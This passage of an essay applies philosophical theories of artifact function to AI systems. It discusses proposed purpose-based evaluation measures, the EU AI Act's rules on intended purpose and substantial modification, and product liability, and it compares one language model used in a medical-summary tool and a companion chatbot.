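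The 2025 article extends the teleological approach to general-purpose AI. It offers metrics for comparing systems and suggestions for a common framework for designing benchmarks. Such a benchmark might test a chatbot on the uses that its maker and customers agree on, and report separately on the uses that only one side recognises. For the bank, this would mean first testing answers about charges and balances, then finding out how much harm the tax advice does.

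### What would count against the proposals

A vaguer list of functions can raise the scores on these measures, even though the measures are supposed to solve the problem of vagueness. Suppose the bank adds a fifth function to its list, "answer any other question", which covers the tax advice, letters and homework. People now use four of the five designed functions, and every use is a designed one, so transparency rises to 0.8 and control to 1, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Fumagalli and colleagues want producers and consumers to choose from a standard list of functions. That would help, but whoever wrote the list would have to decide how specific an entry must be.

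The formulas also leave out how well a system works. The empty plastic disc would score 1 on both measures if its maker and its buyer both believed it was a smoke detector. The third step of the cycle should reveal the fault, but the formulas don't include the result of that step. They don't account for the stakes either, although wrong tax advice can harm a customer far more than a wrong homework answer.

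Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their evaluation strategy in practice. It would count against the strategy if trained assessors produced very different lists for the same chatbot, or if high-scoring systems harmed or disappointed their users as often as others did.

The underlying idea is stronger than the measures. In 2024 Fumagalli and colleagues argued that even an improved ChatGPT might be a bad choice for mathematics lessons, because its purpose is not to make students learn. Their complaint that it failed at simple mathematics is long out of date, but progress has if anything strengthened their argument, since a pupil can now have it do almost any exercise.

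They also suggest a public register in which makers would declare what their systems are for, much as food companies label ingredients. *AI as a constituted system* describes such a declaration, which the firm BlockScience wrote for its own use, covering its language-model system KMS-GPT. The system's stated purpose is to provide an accessible, interactive source of knowledge that augments existing work practices. The firm also listed the people in direct contact with the system and the values it should respect, which include keeping confidential data out of it. An auditor could check whether anyone had entered confidential data, but would find it much harder to show that the system had failed to augment work practices.

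In *Artefacts as Realizers*, Vaccari and Parente raise a more basic objection to accounts that define artifacts by their intended human purpose. They propose to move beyond function by treating artifacts as "realizers" that bring about "realizations". This is a good reason to study what chatbots bring about as well as what people meant them to do. But a customer with a complaint still needs to know what the maker offered.

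### Purposes in the EU AI Act

Lawmakers had to decide whose account of a system's purpose counts, because many duties in the European Union's AI Act depend on how people use a system. The Act adopted in 2024 contains four definitions that matter here:

- **Intended purpose** is the use for which the provider intends an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.
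- **Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, that one can reasonably foresee.
- **A general-purpose AI model** is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems.
- **A serious incident** is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights.

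The first definition comes from product safety law, where a product usually has an obvious use. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* notes that this definition is awkward to apply to systems such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which have no specific purpose. While the law was still being negotiated, Boine and Rolnick (2023) compared the attempt to fitting a square peg into a round hole in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*.

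The final Act addresses part of this problem by treating the model and the system built on it separately. One model can underpin many systems, each with its own obligations, as a commentator's essay, *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, points out. The model's provider has some duties whatever firms build on the model, including giving those firms documentation. It can still be hard to say which models are general enough to count. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, examines how to categorise them.

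Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, have the heaviest duties. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems, including recruitment software, and until August 2028 for others. According to the same essay, policymakers had concluded that the necessary standards and assessment bodies were not ready.

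Article 25 of the Act covers people who change what a system is for. Suppose a company takes a general office assistant, which its maker never offered for recruitment, and sets it up to rank job applicants. This change of intended purpose makes the system high-risk, so the law treats the company as its provider. The company must then manage the risks, keep technical documentation and have the system assessed. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate and supply information unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. A company that uses the same assistant to write poems for an office party takes on none of these duties, because that use isn't high-risk.

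Houkes and Vermaas would similarly count the company as a designer if it devised a new use plan and passed it on. The law is stricter, since the company becomes a provider even if it never tells anyone about the new use.

Article 25 gives a reason to assign responsibility to the company, but it doesn't follow that the original maker should have none. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find it puzzling that a technology's harmless uses should excuse its provider from responsibility for the harmful ones. In the recruitment case, if the maker knew that thousands of companies were ranking applicants with its assistant, it would be odd to excuse the maker because other customers used the assistant to write poems. Grimmelmann and Widder identify six factors that determine when a provider can persuasively appeal to its technology's generality.

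### Foreseeable use and product liability

The AI Act mainly sets rules for what companies must do before and after they sell a system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive concerns compensation for people injured by defective products. It explicitly covers software, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider how the maker presented the product and its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. A maker therefore can't escape liability just by stating a narrow purpose. The court must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning after its sale affects its safety.

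Two of the rules bear on earlier disputes about malfunction. First, if a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A smoke alarm that stays silent is an obvious case, even though it does not cause the fire. Second, a product is not defective merely because a better one has since come onto the market. Cleaner cars alone would therefore not make an old car defective, although Floridi and colleagues might say that it had started to misfunction.

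The provisions draw on different ideas of function.

| Provision | What it depends on | Closest idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended purpose | What the provider has told people the system is for | The intentional theory, especially use plans |
| Foreseeable misuse | What users are likely to do anyway | Accidental functions |
| General-purpose model | What the model can do, and what people can build with it | The causal-role theory |
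| Change of intended purpose | Who gives the system its new use | Kroes's assignment of functions |
| Serious incident | The harm that follows | Floridi and colleagues' misfunction |
| Defective product | The safety people have a right to expect | Franssen's view of instructions as promises, extended to foreseeable uses |

The general-purpose model resembles Röhl and Jansen's heat exchanger, because the law describes its capacities, while its function depends on the surrounding system. None of the provisions resembles the etiological theory very closely. To decide whether a company must have its recruitment system assessed, an official doesn't need to know why people copied earlier language models.

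### When a changed system is still the same system

Companies often retrain and reconfigure AI systems after selling them. A regulator who has approved a system must then decide whether the approval still covers the changed system. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

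In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), Andrea Ferrario (not the Ferrario of the proposal about purposes) argues that this rule presupposes a view of what makes a system the same. He starts from Carrara and Vermaas's 2009 framework, in which two artifacts can count as the same only if they were designed to do the same thing and share an operational principle (how their parts work together) and a normal configuration (how those parts are usually arranged). Social context also matters, because people in different settings may expect different things of the same device. Materials matter less, so an alarm with a metal case can count as the same as one with a plastic case.

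In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Ferrario adapted this framework to AI, and the 2026 paper applies that version to the law. He represents a system's context by its trustworthiness profile, a documented set of commitments about matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, and its trustworthiness level, a number that summarises how well the system meets those commitments at a given time. A system remains the same over time if its function, profile and level all stay the same, and two systems are the same at one time if they share all three.

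Ferrario tests the criteria on a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease mainly affects older people, so the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds constraints against age bias and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. By Ferrario's criteria, the clinicians are probably right, because the new constraints and explanations changed the profile. The provider would have a better case if its original commitments had allowed for these updates.

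His other case concerns two face-recognition systems that a vendor offers to different airports. They are equally accurate, but system A is faster and costs much more. The authorities want to treat the two as the same, arguing that speed makes no difference when passengers are standing in a queue anyway. According to Ferrario, the AI Act has no test for this kind of sameness and largely leaves it to other rules. Under his criteria, the systems count as the same if speed is not among the commitments and everything else is equal. If speed is among them and raises A's level, the systems differ, which supports the vendor's side. The dispute is therefore mostly about who writes the list of commitments.

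The requirement of an equal level also seems too strict. Suppose a diagnostic system slowly becomes less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners. If a lower level means that the old system no longer exists, nobody can say that the system they bought has got worse. Ferrario's summary number can stay the same despite a small loss of accuracy, but it can also hide a change that matters. If the level is the average of accuracy and fairness, a system that scores 0.90 and 0.80 has the same level, 0.85, as one that scores 0.95 and 0.75, even though the second treats some patients worse.

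A regulator could follow Ferrario's practical advice without accepting his criteria. He recommends that providers state intended purposes precisely enough to test and report on trustworthiness in a standard form, so that people can compare systems and track them over time.

### One model in two products

Suppose two firms license the same language model. One uses it to summarise medical notes for hospital doctors, and the other sells it as a companion chatbot. In both products, the model performs the same operation, predicting text from the text it has received.

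| | Medical notes | Companion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct aim | A short, accurate summary of a patient's record | A friendly conversation |
| Ultimate aim | Better care | Less loneliness for the user, and a subscription for the firm |
| Function | To pick out what the next doctor needs and add nothing | To respond warmly and remember what the user has told it |
| Context of use | Trained staff who can open the full record | One person, often alone, with nobody checking |
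| Failure of function | It leaves out a penicillin allergy | It asks after the user's mother, whose death he mentioned last week |
| Misuse | A doctor uses a summary to decide who gets promoted | A user asks it whether to stop taking a medicine |
| Wrong setting | The hospital keeps its records in a language the firm never tested | A child uses an app made for adults |
| Purpose missed | The summary is accurate, but the doctor has no time to read it | The user enjoys the chats and stops seeing his friends |

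The standards differ even when the input is the same. Suppose a man's hospital record contains the remark that he stopped taking his blood pressure tablets last week and feels wonderful. A good summary would note that he has stopped the tablets, and when. If he typed the same remark into the companion app, that summary would be an odd but harmless reply. "Good for you, you know your own body" would be warm and attentive, as the firm intended, but it might encourage him to stay off the tablets and so contribute to a stroke.

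The companion's maker could answer that it never offered medical advice. Under the 2024 scheme, medical advice is an undesigned use, so it lowers the app's control score, and the maker can try to restrict it. But people who talk to an app every evening will predictably mention their health. A court applying the new directive would have to consider that foreseeable use as well as the app store description.

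By Ferrario's criteria, the two products are different systems because they have different functions and commitments. So good results from the hospital wouldn't show that the companion is safe, although both firms could learn from a fault in the model they share.

It is harder to say who decides the companion's ultimate aim. The doctors, the hospital and the firm that summarises notes broadly agree that patients should get better care. The companion's user and maker agree about the conversation but may disagree about its purpose. Someone who talks to the app for three hours a night looks like a success in the firm's usage figures, whether or not he is less lonely. De Jong and De Haro observe that an artifact's direct aim expresses a particular interpretation of its ultimate aim. Here the firm has interpreted relief from loneliness as pleasant conversation with a machine, but it could have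 built an app that talked for twenty minutes and then suggested ringing a friend.
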